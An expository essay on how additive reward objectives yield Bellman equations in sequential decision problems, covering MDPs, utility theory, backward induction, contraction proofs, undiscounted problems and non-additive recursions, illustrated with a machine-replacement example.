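# Additive objectives in sequential decisions: how they yield Bellman equations and what they assume about time

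## Sequential decisions and the scoring of whole courses of events

In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes several choices, and each choice changes the situation in which it makes the next. Examples include a firm deciding every month whether to replace a machine and a household deciding every year how much to save. To compare plans, one needs a way to score a whole course of events from the first step to the last. The usual way is to give each step a number, called its reward, and add up the rewards. Using this sum is a choice of objective that makes fairly strong assumptions, though many treatments introduce it as if it were part of the problem.

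Richard Bellman began to work on "multistage decision processes" at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1949, and a year later he named his method dynamic programming. In autobiographical passages collected by Dreyfus in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), he recalls coming to see a solution as "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do" rather than merely a set of numbers or functions of time. His principle of optimality states that after the first decision, the rest of an optimal plan must also be optimal. This let him search over single decisions where others had searched over whole sequences. Economists had used discounted sums of utility since the 1930s, and Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes.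 Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, later adopted Bellman's equations. It also generalised the additive objective into the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward.

### States, actions and policies

Suppose a workshop owns one machine, which is either good or worn each morning. The owner can run it or overhaul it. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it good with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. An overhaul takes the whole day, costs 5, and always leaves the machine good the next morning.

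The states are good and worn, the actions are running and overhauling, and the rewards are 10, 4 and −5. The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of state s′ tomorrow given state s and action a today. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, such as (good, run), (good, run), (worn, overhaul), (good, run). A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, such as "run the machine when it is good, overhaul it when it is worn". Once the owner has chosen a policy, every trajectory has a definite probability. Under this policy, and starting from a good machine, the four-day trajectory above has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16.

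A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) also includes a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ in the definition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a "controlled Markov process", which has states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards. The separate name is useful because it distinguishes how the world changes from what the agent wants.

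A process has the Markov property if, given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state. Whether the property holds depends on what the state includes. If a machine wears out faster after each overhaul, describing it as "good" is not enough, and the state must also include the number of overhauls so far. At the extreme, one can take the entire history as the state, so with ordinary probabilities some adequate summary of the past always exists, as Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) point out in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. An agent that cannot observe the state directly can use its probabilities for the hidden states as the summary.

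In general, a policy may use everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state, and uses it in the same way at every date. How well a stationary policy can do depends partly on the horizon, the number of steps before the process ends. Suppose the workshop will close on a known day. With two days left and a worn machine, running it twice earns 8, while overhauling it and then running it once earns 5. With three days left, overhauling is better. It costs 5, and the machine then earns 10 the next day and an expected 8.8 on the last day, for a total of 13.8, compared with 12 from running the worn machine on all three days. The best action with a worn machine therefore depends on the date, even though the machine behaves the same way throughout.

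An infinite-horizon problem has no final stage. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) called the infinite process "fictitious" but used it because a single function then replaces a sequence of functions, one for each number of stages left.

### Objectives over trajectories

In its general form, an objective ranks whole trajectories. Rosas and colleagues split the general problem into three parts: the probabilities with which a policy generates trajectories, a return that scores each trajectory, and an aggregation rule that reduces the distribution of possible scores to one number. The return need not be a sum, and the aggregation need not be an average. The workshop's owner might score a trajectory by its worst day, by the longest stretch without an overhaul, or by whether the machine is good at the end. In Bellman's general formulation of 1954, the agent maximises a function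 of the final state. The summed return appears in one of his examples, where a resource is divided between two uses that each yield a return at every stage and consume part of what was put in.

Two states and two actions allow up to 4^20 trajectories of twenty days, about a trillion, and an unrestricted scoring could need a separate number for each. Scoring by a sum of rewards needs only a table of four numbers, one for each pair of state and action. But the owner can then no longer express most of the possible rankings, including the one by the longest stretch without an overhaul, unless the state carries more information.

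Ranking trajectories is still not quite enough, because a policy rarely guarantees one. It yields a lottery, in the technical sense of a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and the owner has to compare lotteries. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem about such comparisons. It rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
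- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, it remains so when the agent faces, in both cases, the same chance of getting some third lottery N instead.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to measure u. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4. If Amsterdam and Cardiff are instead assigned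 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. The new scale is 4u + 1, so it carries the same information. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the agent's preferences fix everything else about it.

Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people deny this, though they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. The Allais paradox is a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. Many people prefer a certain $2400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2500 to a 34% chance of $2400. The second pair of options differs from the first only in that a 66% chance of $2400, common to both options, is replaced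 with a 66% chance of nothing. Independence implies that this change should not affect which option they prefer.

For sequential problems, the most important feature of the theorem is that it makes no reference to time. An outcome can be a holiday or a forty-year trajectory, and the theorem gives one number per outcome either way. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh observe that applying it to trajectories treats each one as a separate item and uses none of the structure of states and steps. Suppose a diner wants fish for dinner after meat at lunch, and meat for dinner after fish at lunch. These preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but no sum of separate scores for lunch and dinner represents them, and the diner has to remember lunch to choose dinner.

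The theorem's sum is over alternative trajectories, only one of which will happen, whereas an additive return is a sum over the steps of a single trajectory, all of which happen. The independence axiom justifies the first sum and has no bearing on the second. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total earnings satisfies the axioms, but its utility u for a trajectory is not a sum of daily rewards.

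### Three standard sums

Write r_t for the reward of step t, counting from t = 0. The finite total, for a horizon of T steps, is

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}.

The discounted total, for an infinite horizon, is

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The long-run average is the limit, as T grows without bound, of

(r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}) / T.

For the four-day trajectory above, the rewards are 10, 10, −5 and 10, which total 25. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 10 + 9 − 4.05 + 7.29 = 22.24. The average is of interest only over an endless run. In the long run, an owner who overhauls the machine whenever it is worn finds it good on five days out of six and earns an average of 7.5 a day, while an owner who never overhauls it averages 4 a day.

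Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite. If no reward is larger than 10 in size, the discounted total at γ = 0.9 cannot exceed 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. But γ also affects what the agent does. At γ = 0.9, running a worn machine forever is worth 40, and overhauling it whenever it is worn is worth about 64. At γ = 0.5, running it forever is worth 8, and overhauling it first lowers the value to 4. The long-run average, by contrast, does not depend on rewards from any finite initial period, so acting badly for the first thousand days and then following a good policy scores the same as following that policy from the start.

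The finite total, the discounted total and the average over T steps are all weighted sums, with a weight w_t for date t. In the finite total, w_t is 1 up to the last step and 0 afterwards. In the discounted total, it is γ^t. In the average, it is 1/T, which goes to 0 as T grows, so the long-run average is, strictly speaking, a limit of additive objectives, and no single step contributes to it.

Adding the same constant to the utility of every trajectory leaves their ranking unchanged, but adding it to every reward can change the ranking when trajectories differ in length. Adding 1 to every reward raises the score of every twenty-step trajectory by 20, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent can end the process early, the same change raises the scores of longer trajectories by more and may reverse its choice.

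### Four ideas that often travel together

The standard formalism combines several assumptions, each of which can hold while another fails. In the definition that Roijers and colleagues give, the next state depends on the past only through the present state, the probabilities and rewards do not depend on the date, the return is typically a sum, and the definition includes the discount factor γ.

An objective is additive if the score of a trajectory is a sum of terms, one for each step, and no term depends on what happens at other steps. The terms need not be discounted. For example, a golf score is the total number of strokes over eighteen holes, and a stroke on the last hole counts as much as a stroke on the first.

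Discounting means that the weight of a reward falls with delay, and it does not require additivity. Suppose a child judges a coming holiday by its single best day, and a treat next week counts less for the child than the same treat tomorrow. The holiday's score is then the largest of the discounted rewards γ^t r_t, not their sum.

Time homogeneity means that the rules of the problem do not depend on the date. For discounted weights, the fixed rule is that each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same γ. Homogeneity can hold without the Markov property. Suppose drivers lose their licence at the third speeding offence, whatever the year. If the state records only that the police have stopped a licensed driver for speeding, it does not determine whether the driver will have a licence tomorrow, because that depends on earlier offences. Adding the number of past offences to the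 state restores the Markov property.

The Markov property can hold without time homogeneity. In a country with a monsoon, a forecaster who knows today's weather and the date might learn nothing more about tomorrow from past weather, even though rain is far more likely after a clear day in July than after one in March. The Markov property also does not imply additivity. Past tosses of a fair coin do not affect the next one, but if a series of tosses is scored by its longest run of heads, the score is not a sum of separate scores for each toss.

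The coin shows why it helps to treat the world and the objective separately, as Rosas and colleagues do formally. They use one summary of the past to predict the next state and another, possibly different, summary to calculate the next contribution to the return. For the coin, prediction requires no memory, but scoring requires the lengths of the current run and the longest run so far. The two summaries also differ under ordinary discounting if one measures every weight from the starting date. The summary for the return must then include the running factor γ^t, even when prediction requires only the present state. One can also include the date in the state. Bellman remarked in 1954, about a problem in continuous time, that one can always remove an explicit dependence on t by introducing another variable.

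## From a sum of rewards to a Bellman equation

With an additive objective, an agent can find an optimal policy by comparing the actions available in each state instead of whole trajectories, provided it knows the return it can expect from each possible next state. The Bellman equation is the formula for this comparison.

This section uses a machine example with rounder numbers than the workshop's. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it worn in the next period with probability 0.5. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. The owner can instead replace a worn machine, which earns 0 in that period and provides a good machine in the next.

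### The derivation

Suppose the present state is s and n steps remain. The return over those steps is

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^{n−1}r_{n−1},

where γ can be 1 as long as n is finite. The agent takes a first action a and then follows some policy π. The first line of the derivation splits off the first reward:

G = r_0 + γG′, with G′ = r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^{n−2}r_{n−1}.

This works because regrouping the terms of a sum does not change the total, and because γ is a factor of every term after the first. G′ has the same form as G, but with one fewer step.

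The next line conditions on the next state s′:

E[G | s, a] = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · E[r_0 + γG′ | s, a, s′],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The property used here is the tower property of expectation. An expectation equals the weighted average of the expectations one would have after learning some further fact, in this case the next state. This line would hold for any return, additive or not.

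Linearity of expectation then separates the two terms:

E[G | s, a] = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · E[G′ | s, a, s′].

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent. The first reward depends only on s and a, so it is the same for every next state and can be taken outside the expectation.

What remains is the expected later return, given s, a and s′. By the Markov property, s and a have no influence on later transitions once s′ is known, and each later reward depends only on the state and action of its own step. The expected later return is therefore just the value of following π for n − 1 steps from s′. Calling this value V^π_{n−1}(s′) gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

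V^π_n(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π_{n−1}(s′),

where a is the action that the policy prescribes in s. There is no maximisation in it yet.

Let V_n(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s in n steps. To find it, one has to maximise over the first action and the later policy together. One can do this in two stages, by finding the best later policy for each first action and then choosing the best first action:

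V_n(s) = max_a max_π { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π_{n−1}(s′) }.

*On the Principle of Optimality for Nonstationary Deterministic Dynamic Programming* (Kamihigashi, 2007) proves that a maximisation over two variables can always be split this way, even when no best choice exists and a least upper bound has to replace the maximum.

The last line moves the maximisation over later policies inside the sum. Three facts allow this. The reward r(s, a) does not depend on the later policy, so it is a constant in the inner maximisation. The factor γ and the probabilities are never negative, so a higher value at any next state cannot lower the sum. And the agent sees which state it has reached before it acts again, so it can use the best continuation for each next state. If one continuation is best after a breakdown and another is best otherwise, a policy can simply include both. The result is the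 Bellman equation for the optimal value:

V_n(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{n−1}(s′) }.

The third fact is easy to overlook. An agent that had to fix its actions in advance, without seeing the state, would have to use the same sequence of actions whatever the next state. The best average that a single sequence achieves is at most the average of the best values achievable from each next state separately, and usually less, so the equation in this form would usually overstate the value for such an agent.

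Rosas and colleagues give general requirements for the way of averaging over chance. It must satisfy the tower property and allow a known reward to be moved outside the average. For the optimal value, it must also be monotonic, meaning that better outcomes never produce a worse average. Ordinary expectation combined with addition meets all three requirements. Some other combinations do too, and they yield their own recursions.

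### Why past rewards drop out

The derivation starts from the present state and ignores everything earned before. To see why this is legitimate, suppose that the agent has already collected a discounted total of C over k steps. The score of the whole trajectory will be

C + γ^k G,

where G is the return from now on. C is the same whatever the agent does next, so it adds the same constant to the expected score of every option. The factor γ^k is also common to all options, and it is positive. The option with the highest expected G is therefore the best one for every value of C.

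Suppose the machine is worn, two periods remain and there is no discounting. Running the machine twice earns 8, and replacing it and then running the new one earns 10. The totals would be 38 and 40 if the owner had already earned 30, or 11 and 13 if the owner had earned only 3. Replacement is better by 2 in both cases, so the owner doesn't need a record of past earnings to make the choice.

Past earnings can still matter if they change what the agent can do. If the owner has to pay for a replacement out of cash in hand, the state has to include the amount of cash, because it determines which actions are available. Past earnings then matter only through their effect on the future, and their contribution to the score still doesn't affect the choice of action.

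Roijers and colleagues note that the Bellman equation explicitly relies on additive returns, and they show by example how a nonlinear score breaks the additivity. An agent collects two kinds of reward, and its score is a penalty for falling short of the target (3, 3), with most of the weight on the larger shortfall. One step yields (0, 3) and the next yields (3, 0). The total reaches the target exactly and scores 0, but the two steps scored separately get −1.515 each, which sums to −3.03. By the same formula, a yield of (3, 0) raises the score by 1.515 if the agent already has (0, 3), but by only 0.015 if it has nothing. The value of the next reward depends on what the agent has already collected, so past rewards are no longer a constant that cancels.

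### The principle of optimality as a consequence

Bellman's principle of optimality is that the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state it has reached. In 1954 he called the principle "intuitive" and derived his equations from it. One can prove the principle when the objective is additive.

Suppose a policy is optimal from s and begins with action a, but its continuation from some next state s′ is not optimal. Then another continuation from s′ has an expected return higher by some d > 0. Suppose the agent instead switches to that continuation if the first transition leads to s′, and otherwise follows the original policy. The first reward and the returns from all other next states stay the same, so the expected return from s rises by γP(s′ | s, a)d. If γ and P(s′ | s, a) are positive, this increase contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal.

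The condition on the probability is necessary. Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, gives a counterexample to one reading of the principle. In it, a policy prescribes a foolish action in a state that is possible but has probability zero. Such states can arise when, for example, the next state is a point drawn at random from an interval, where each single point has probability zero. Acting foolishly at one such point does not change the expected return, so the whole policy is still optimal although its continuation from that point is not. One can make the principle hold by redefining optimality, but the new definition is weaker. Porteus advises arguing from the optimality equations instead of the principle.

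Recent work follows this advice in effect, by defining the principle through the value function. A policy is greedy for a function V if in every state it chooses an action that maximises the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using V to value the next state. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (Peng, Stachurski and Yang, 2026) defines Bellman's principle as the statement that the optimal policies are exactly the policies that are greedy for the optimal value function. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) proves this equivalence for finite problems that meet a stability condition. The equivalence gives more than Bellman's original statement. Every optimal policy is greedy, and conversely any agent that knows the optimal values and chooses the best action by looking only one step ahead will act optimally.

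Economists also use the name "principle of optimality" for the claim that the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation. Kamihigashi showed that, for additive objectives without chance, this claim is true if and only if the equation's right-hand side never contains the undefined expression −∞ + ∞. The rewards may vary with the date, they may be unbounded, and they need not be discounted. Kamihigashi illustrates the exception with a single choice between two states that the agent can never leave. Moving to the first state earns 0, and staying there earns 0 in every period. Moving to the second earns −∞, but staying there earns 1 in every period. The second path has a total of −∞, but the value of being in the second state is +∞, so adding the first reward to that value gives −∞ + ∞. Such cases are rare in practice, so the equation hardly needs discounting, although solving it over an infinite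 horizon may still require it.

### Backward induction

When the number of steps is finite, one can solve the equation by starting at the end. With no steps left, nothing more can be earned, so V_0 is 0 in every state. The equation then gives V_1 from V_0, V_2 from V_1, and so on. This procedure is called backward induction. For the machine without discounting, it gives the following values:

| Periods left | Good: run | Worn: run | Worn: replace | Values (good, worn) |
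|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | (10, 4) |
| 2 | 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 17 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 10 = 10 | (17, 10) |
| 3 | 10 + 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 10 = 23.5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 0 + 17 = 17 | (23.5, 17) |

With one period left, the owner runs a worn machine, because a new one would arrive too late to earn anything. With two or more periods left, the owner replaces it. Replacement gives up 4 now so that the owner starts the next period with a good machine, which by the recursion is always worth between 6 and 7 more than a worn one.

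Each row uses only the row above it. To find the best decision with three periods left, one does not need to remember which decisions led to the values 17 and 10 or reconsider the inferior continuations. Because the constant cancels, a continuation that is worse from a given state is worse after every possible history, so one can discard it.

Backward induction takes far less computation than enumerating every plan. Over twenty periods, a plan for the machine specifies for each period whether to replace a worn machine, so there are 2^20 plans, or about a million. Enumeration would compute the expected return of each, while backward induction computes three numbers per period, 60 in all. In general, with S states, A actions and T steps, there are A^(S×T) plans that depend on the state and the step. Backward induction considers every action in every state at every step and averages over at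 most S next states each time, so it needs at most T × S² × A multiplications. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 8,000 multiplications, while the number of plans is 4^200, which has 121 digits. There would be vastly more plans if they could also depend on the whole history, but for an additive objective none would be better than the best plan that depends only on the state and the step. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) explains that an agent that observes the state fully can choose an optimal action from the current state and step alone.

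Bellman attributed the amount of computation enumeration requires to "a demand for too much information". When chance affects the outcome, one cannot even write the later decisions as a simple sequence, because the right decision depends on what has happened by then.

Backward induction still takes more computation as the number of states grows, and additivity over time does not reduce that number. If the workshop had thirty such machines and had to plan for them together, there would be 2^30 states, about a billion.

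### Problems that never end

An endless problem has no last step from which to work backwards. But if the rules do not depend on the date, the problem that starts tomorrow is the same as the one that starts today, so one function V can take the place of both V_n and V_{n−1}:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }.

The unknown function now stands on both sides. For the machine with γ = 0.9, the equations are

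V(good) = 10 + 0.45 V(good) + 0.45 V(worn),

V(worn) = max { 4 + 0.9 V(worn), 0.9 V(good) }.

Suppose the owner always replaces a worn machine. Then V(worn) = 0.9 V(good), and substituting this into the first equation gives V(good) = 10/0.145 ≈ 68.97 and V(worn) ≈ 62.07. Running the worn machine for one period and then returning to this policy would yield 4 + 0.9 × 62.07 ≈ 59.86, which is less than 62.07, so these values solve the equations. If the owner always ran a worn machine instead, it would be worth 40 and a good one about 50.91. Replacing the worn machine would then be worth 0.9 × 50.91 ≈ 45.82, which is more than 40, so these values do not solve the equations.

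With thousands of states, we cannot test every policy this way, and we need to know beforehand that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. The usual proof treats the right-hand side of the equation as an operator T. T turns any guess f about the values of the states into a new function Tf, whose value at s is the maximum over actions a of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′). A solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point of T, meaning a function that T leaves unchanged.

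The statistician David Blackwell published two conditions in 1965 that are enough to make an operator on bounded functions a contraction, which means that it brings any two functions closer together by at least a fixed factor below 1:

- Monotonicity: if f ≤ g in every state, then Tf ≤ Tg in every state.
- Discounting: adding a constant c to f in every state adds at most γc to Tf, for c ≥ 0 and some γ < 1.

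*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) verifies that the Bellman operator satisfies monotonicity and discounting. Monotonicity holds because the probabilities and γ are not negative. Discounting holds because adding a constant c to every future value adds γc to the value of every option, so the maximum rises by exactly γc and the best option stays the same.

To show that T is a contraction, let d be the largest difference between f and g in any state. Then f ≤ g + d everywhere, and applying T to both sides gives Tf ≤ Tg + γd. Exchanging f and g gives Tg ≤ Tf + γd. So Tf and Tg differ by at most γd in any state.

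There cannot be two different bounded solutions, because T would have to leave both unchanged and also reduce the distance between them. Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that a bounded solution exists. Applying T repeatedly to any starting guess produces a sequence that converges to a fixed point, because each change is at most γ times as large as the one before.

We must show separately that the fixed point is the best achievable return. Applying T to f n times gives the optimal value of an n-step problem that ends with an extra reward f(s), discounted by γ^n, where s is the final state. If f is bounded, this discounted reward goes to zero as n grows, and so does the total discounted reward after step n in the infinite-horizon problem. In the limit, the two problems therefore have the same optimal value. A policy that is greedy with respect to the fixed point achieves this value. Such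 a policy needs only the current state to choose an action, so at least one optimal policy is stationary.

The contraction also bounds the number of iterations needed. If the initial guess is 0 for both states of the machine, the error after n applications of T is at most 68.97 × 0.9^n, so 84 applications guarantee an error below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, it takes 1,106. For γ near 1, the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H*, completed in 1989, gives an approximation algorithm for discounted problems whose rules do not change with the date. Its running time is also proportional to 1/(1 − γ), and to the logarithm of the horizon H, whereas ordinary backward induction takes time proportional to H.

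Applying T repeatedly often yields the optimal policy long before the values converge. After one application, the machine's values are 10 and 4, and replacing a worn machine already looks better than running it (9 versus 7.6). Bellman thought it might be wiser to approximate the optimal policy than the maximum return. He suggested starting from the value of some simple policy, because the approximations then never get worse. Howard's policy iteration computes the exact value of a policy, switches to the greedy policy for that value, and repeats. Starting from the policy of never replacing the machine, with values of 50.91 and 40, it reaches the optimal policy in one switch. The equations for a fixed policy are linear because they contain no maximum, but solving them directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, as van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues note in *General non-linear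 Bellman equations* (2019).

Without boundedness, the Bellman equation can have a false second solution even when γ < 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class notes on SLP's Section 4.1 The Principle of Optimality* (2003) give an example. The state is a number x, and moving from x to y earns x − γy. Each state allows only one move, to −x/γ if x is positive and to x/γ otherwise. From a positive x, the first reward is 2x and every later reward is 0, so the true value is 2x. But V(x) = x also satisfies the Bellman equation, because x − γy + γy = x. The state grows in magnitude by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which exactly offsets the discounting, so the influence of the final payment never disappears. Requiring γ^t V(s_t) to tend to 0 along every possible path rules out the false solution.

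A continuum of states causes a different problem. Light gives an example where states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 for some state-action pairs and 0 for the others. Even if the set of rewarded pairs is regular enough for the standard theory of probability, the set of states from which some action earns 1 may not be. After one maximisation, the expectation in the next step may then be undefined in that theory. Light's theorem therefore assumes that T preserves the needed regularity and that, for any margin, some admissible policy comes within that margin of the maximum in all states at once. Both assumptions hold when there are finitely or countably many states and rewards are bounded.

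### What fails without discounting

At γ = 1, T is still monotonic, but adding a constant c to every future value now adds the full c to Tf. Applying T therefore does not shrink the distance between f and f + c, so T is not a contraction. For the endless problems discussed so far, the equation also has no unique solution, because if V solves it, so does V + c for every c.

At γ = 1, the machine's Bellman equation has no finite solution. Running a worn machine is one of the options, so the equation requires V(worn) ≥ 4 + V(worn), which no finite value satisfies. The values from backward induction keep growing, by about 6.67 per period in the long run. Every policy for this machine has an infinite total reward, so the total cannot distinguish a policy that earns 6.67 per period from one that earns 4.

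Besides discounting and the average reward, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks mention problems in which the total reward stays bounded anyway, for example because the agent is certain to reach a goal state after which every reward is zero. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell called the case γ = 1 "substantially more difficult" than the discounted one and studied it as the limit of discounted problems. This works well for finite problems because, as Hordijk notes, they have a stationary policy that is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. In the machine example, replacing a worn machine is optimal for every γ above the threshold of 0.5, so the owner does not need to know γ exactly.

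If the process is certain to end, the equation can have a unique solution even without discounting. Peng and colleagues study problems in which an agent pays a cost c(x) to continue from state x or a cost e(x) to stop, and wants to minimise the expected total. The Bellman equation is

g(x) = min { e(x), c(x) + E[g(x′)] }.

Adding a constant to a solution does not give another solution here, because the cost of stopping is fixed. The agent may as well stop whenever e(x) ≤ c(x), since continuing for one period costs at least as much. Peng and colleagues assume that this rule ends the process with probability one, and that a single bound holds for the expected cost of continuing until then from every starting state. They prove that an optimal policy exists, that the equation has exactly one solution among bounded non-negative functions, and that the optimal policies are exactly the greedy ones.

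Their proof replaces contraction with a weaker condition. For each fixed policy, repeatedly applying its Bellman equation must lead to the same values from any starting guess, however slowly. After n applications, the error in state x is at most the largest initial error multiplied by the probability that the process is still running after n periods. With discounting, γ^n replaces this probability, and one can interpret γ as the probability that the process survives each step. But γ^n shrinks at the same rate in all states, whereas the probability of still running may fall more and more slowly from one state to the next, leaving no common rate for a contraction argument to use.

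Peng and colleagues apply the result to a classical problem in statistics. A researcher knows that one of two hypotheses is true and can pay for observations one at a time before accepting either. Accepting the wrong one incurs a loss. The state is the current probability of the second hypothesis, and the researcher has no reason to discount. The Bellman equation has a unique solution as long as the two hypotheses predict different distributions of observations. Otherwise, sampling would never change the probability.

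## Objectives that are not sums: other recursions and larger states

Additivity is sufficient for a Bellman equation but not necessary. Suppose a captain wants to maximize a convoy's chance of getting through several straits. A route's score is the product of its survival chances in each strait, and the captain can still plan backwards. One passage through the next strait has a survival chance of 0.9 and leads to a port from which the best chance of finishing is 0.8. Another has a survival chance of 0.95 but leads to a port from which the best chance is 0.7. The first gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second gives 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the captain takes the first without comparing complete routes.

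### Conditions for a recursion

Rosas and colleagues state separate conditions for the dynamics, the return and the treatment of chance. For the dynamics, a summary of the past must, together with the action, determine the probabilities of the next state. One must also be able to update the summary using only its old value, the action and the new state. One can update the number of overhauls so far in this way, by adding 1 after each overhaul. This is not possible for a record of whether the machine has broken down in the last thirty days, because the record doesn't show when a "yes" should change back to "no". Recording the number of days since the last breakdown would solve this problem.

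For the return, the score of a trajectory must have the form

ℓ_0 ⊕ ℓ_1 ⊕ ℓ_2 ⊕ …

Each contribution ℓ_t may depend on the step itself and on an updatable summary of the past. The symbol ⊕ stands for any associative operation, meaning that (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c always equals a ⊕ (b ⊕ c). Because of this, we can group everything after the first step and treat it as a return. Addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers are associative, but the discounted rule r + γv is not. With γ = 0.5 and three rewards of 1, one grouping gives (1 + 0.5) + 0.5 = 2 and the other gives 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Discounting still fits the form if we use addition as the operation and γ^t r_t as the contributions.

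The treatment of chance must satisfy the two requirements from the derivation of the Bellman equation, which are the tower property and the possibility of moving a known contribution outside the average. An agent that ranks gambles by their median outcome meets the second requirement but not the first. Adding a known 3 to every outcome raises the median by 3, as the second requires. The tower property fails, for example, in a gamble with three equally likely branches, where two branches have the equally likely outcomes 0, 5 and 5, and the third has the outcomes 0, 0 and 0. The medians of the branches are 5, 5 and 0, and their median is 5. But five of the nine outcomes are 0, so the median of the whole gamble is 0.

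When all three conditions hold, the value of a fixed policy satisfies

V(z) = F[ ℓ ⊙ V(z′) ].

Here z combines the summary for the dynamics with the summary for the return, F averages over chance, and ⊙ combines a known contribution with the value of what follows. When F is the expectation and both operations are addition, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

The equation for the optimal value also requires monotonicity, meaning that a better continuation never makes the whole worse. A product with a negative factor can violate this condition. If the first factor is −1 and the possible continuations are worth 2 and 5, the better choice is 2, which gives a product of −2. A recursion that always used the highest continuation would give −5. Computing both the highest and lowest achievable values from each state, and using the lowest after a negative factor, fixes this case.

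Conditions of this kind are much older than the general framework. The operations researcher L. G. Mitten published a monotonicity condition for multistage problems in 1964. In *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976) credit George Nemhauser with a sufficient condition that combines monotonicity with separability, which is essentially what they call recursiveness. They add rigorous proofs and distinguish two strengths of monotonicity. If a better continuation always makes the overall score strictly better, then every optimal policy continues optimally, as Bellman's principle says. If a better continuation never lowers the score but may leave it unchanged, the recursion still holds, but an optimal policy may continue badly. Suppose the score is the largest reward, the first reward is 10, and the agent then chooses between 3 and 8. Both choices give a score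 of 10, so a policy that takes the 3 is optimal from the start even though it is not optimal from the second step.

The operation can even change from step to step. Furukawa and Iwamoto divide a budget c into four non-negative amounts so as to maximise

max(x_1, x_2 + x_3x_4).

The state is the money left. If an amount b is left for x_3 and x_4, an even split is best and yields b²/4. One step earlier, when b is left for the last three amounts, choosing x_2 gives x_2 + (b − x_2)²/4. This is largest when x_2 is either 0 or b, so the best result is the larger of b²/4 and b. The first step adds only a comparison with x_1. For a total budget c, the final answer is c if c is at most 4 and c²/4 if it is larger. A budget of 10 yields 25, with 5 each for x_3 and x_4.

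### Products

Products work under chance because expectation allows one to take out a known factor, E[cY] = cE[Y], just as it allows one to take out a known term. If all factors g are non-negative, the recursion is

V_n(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s, a, s′) V_{n−1}(s′),

with V_0 = 1 if nothing follows the last factor. Furukawa and Iwamoto show that non-negative products satisfy the stochastic version of their conditions. They also treat a mixture of sums and products,

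r_0 + β_0r_1 + β_0β_1r_2 + …,

where each β is non-negative and may depend on what happens in its step. The ordinary discounted sum is the special case in which every β equals γ.

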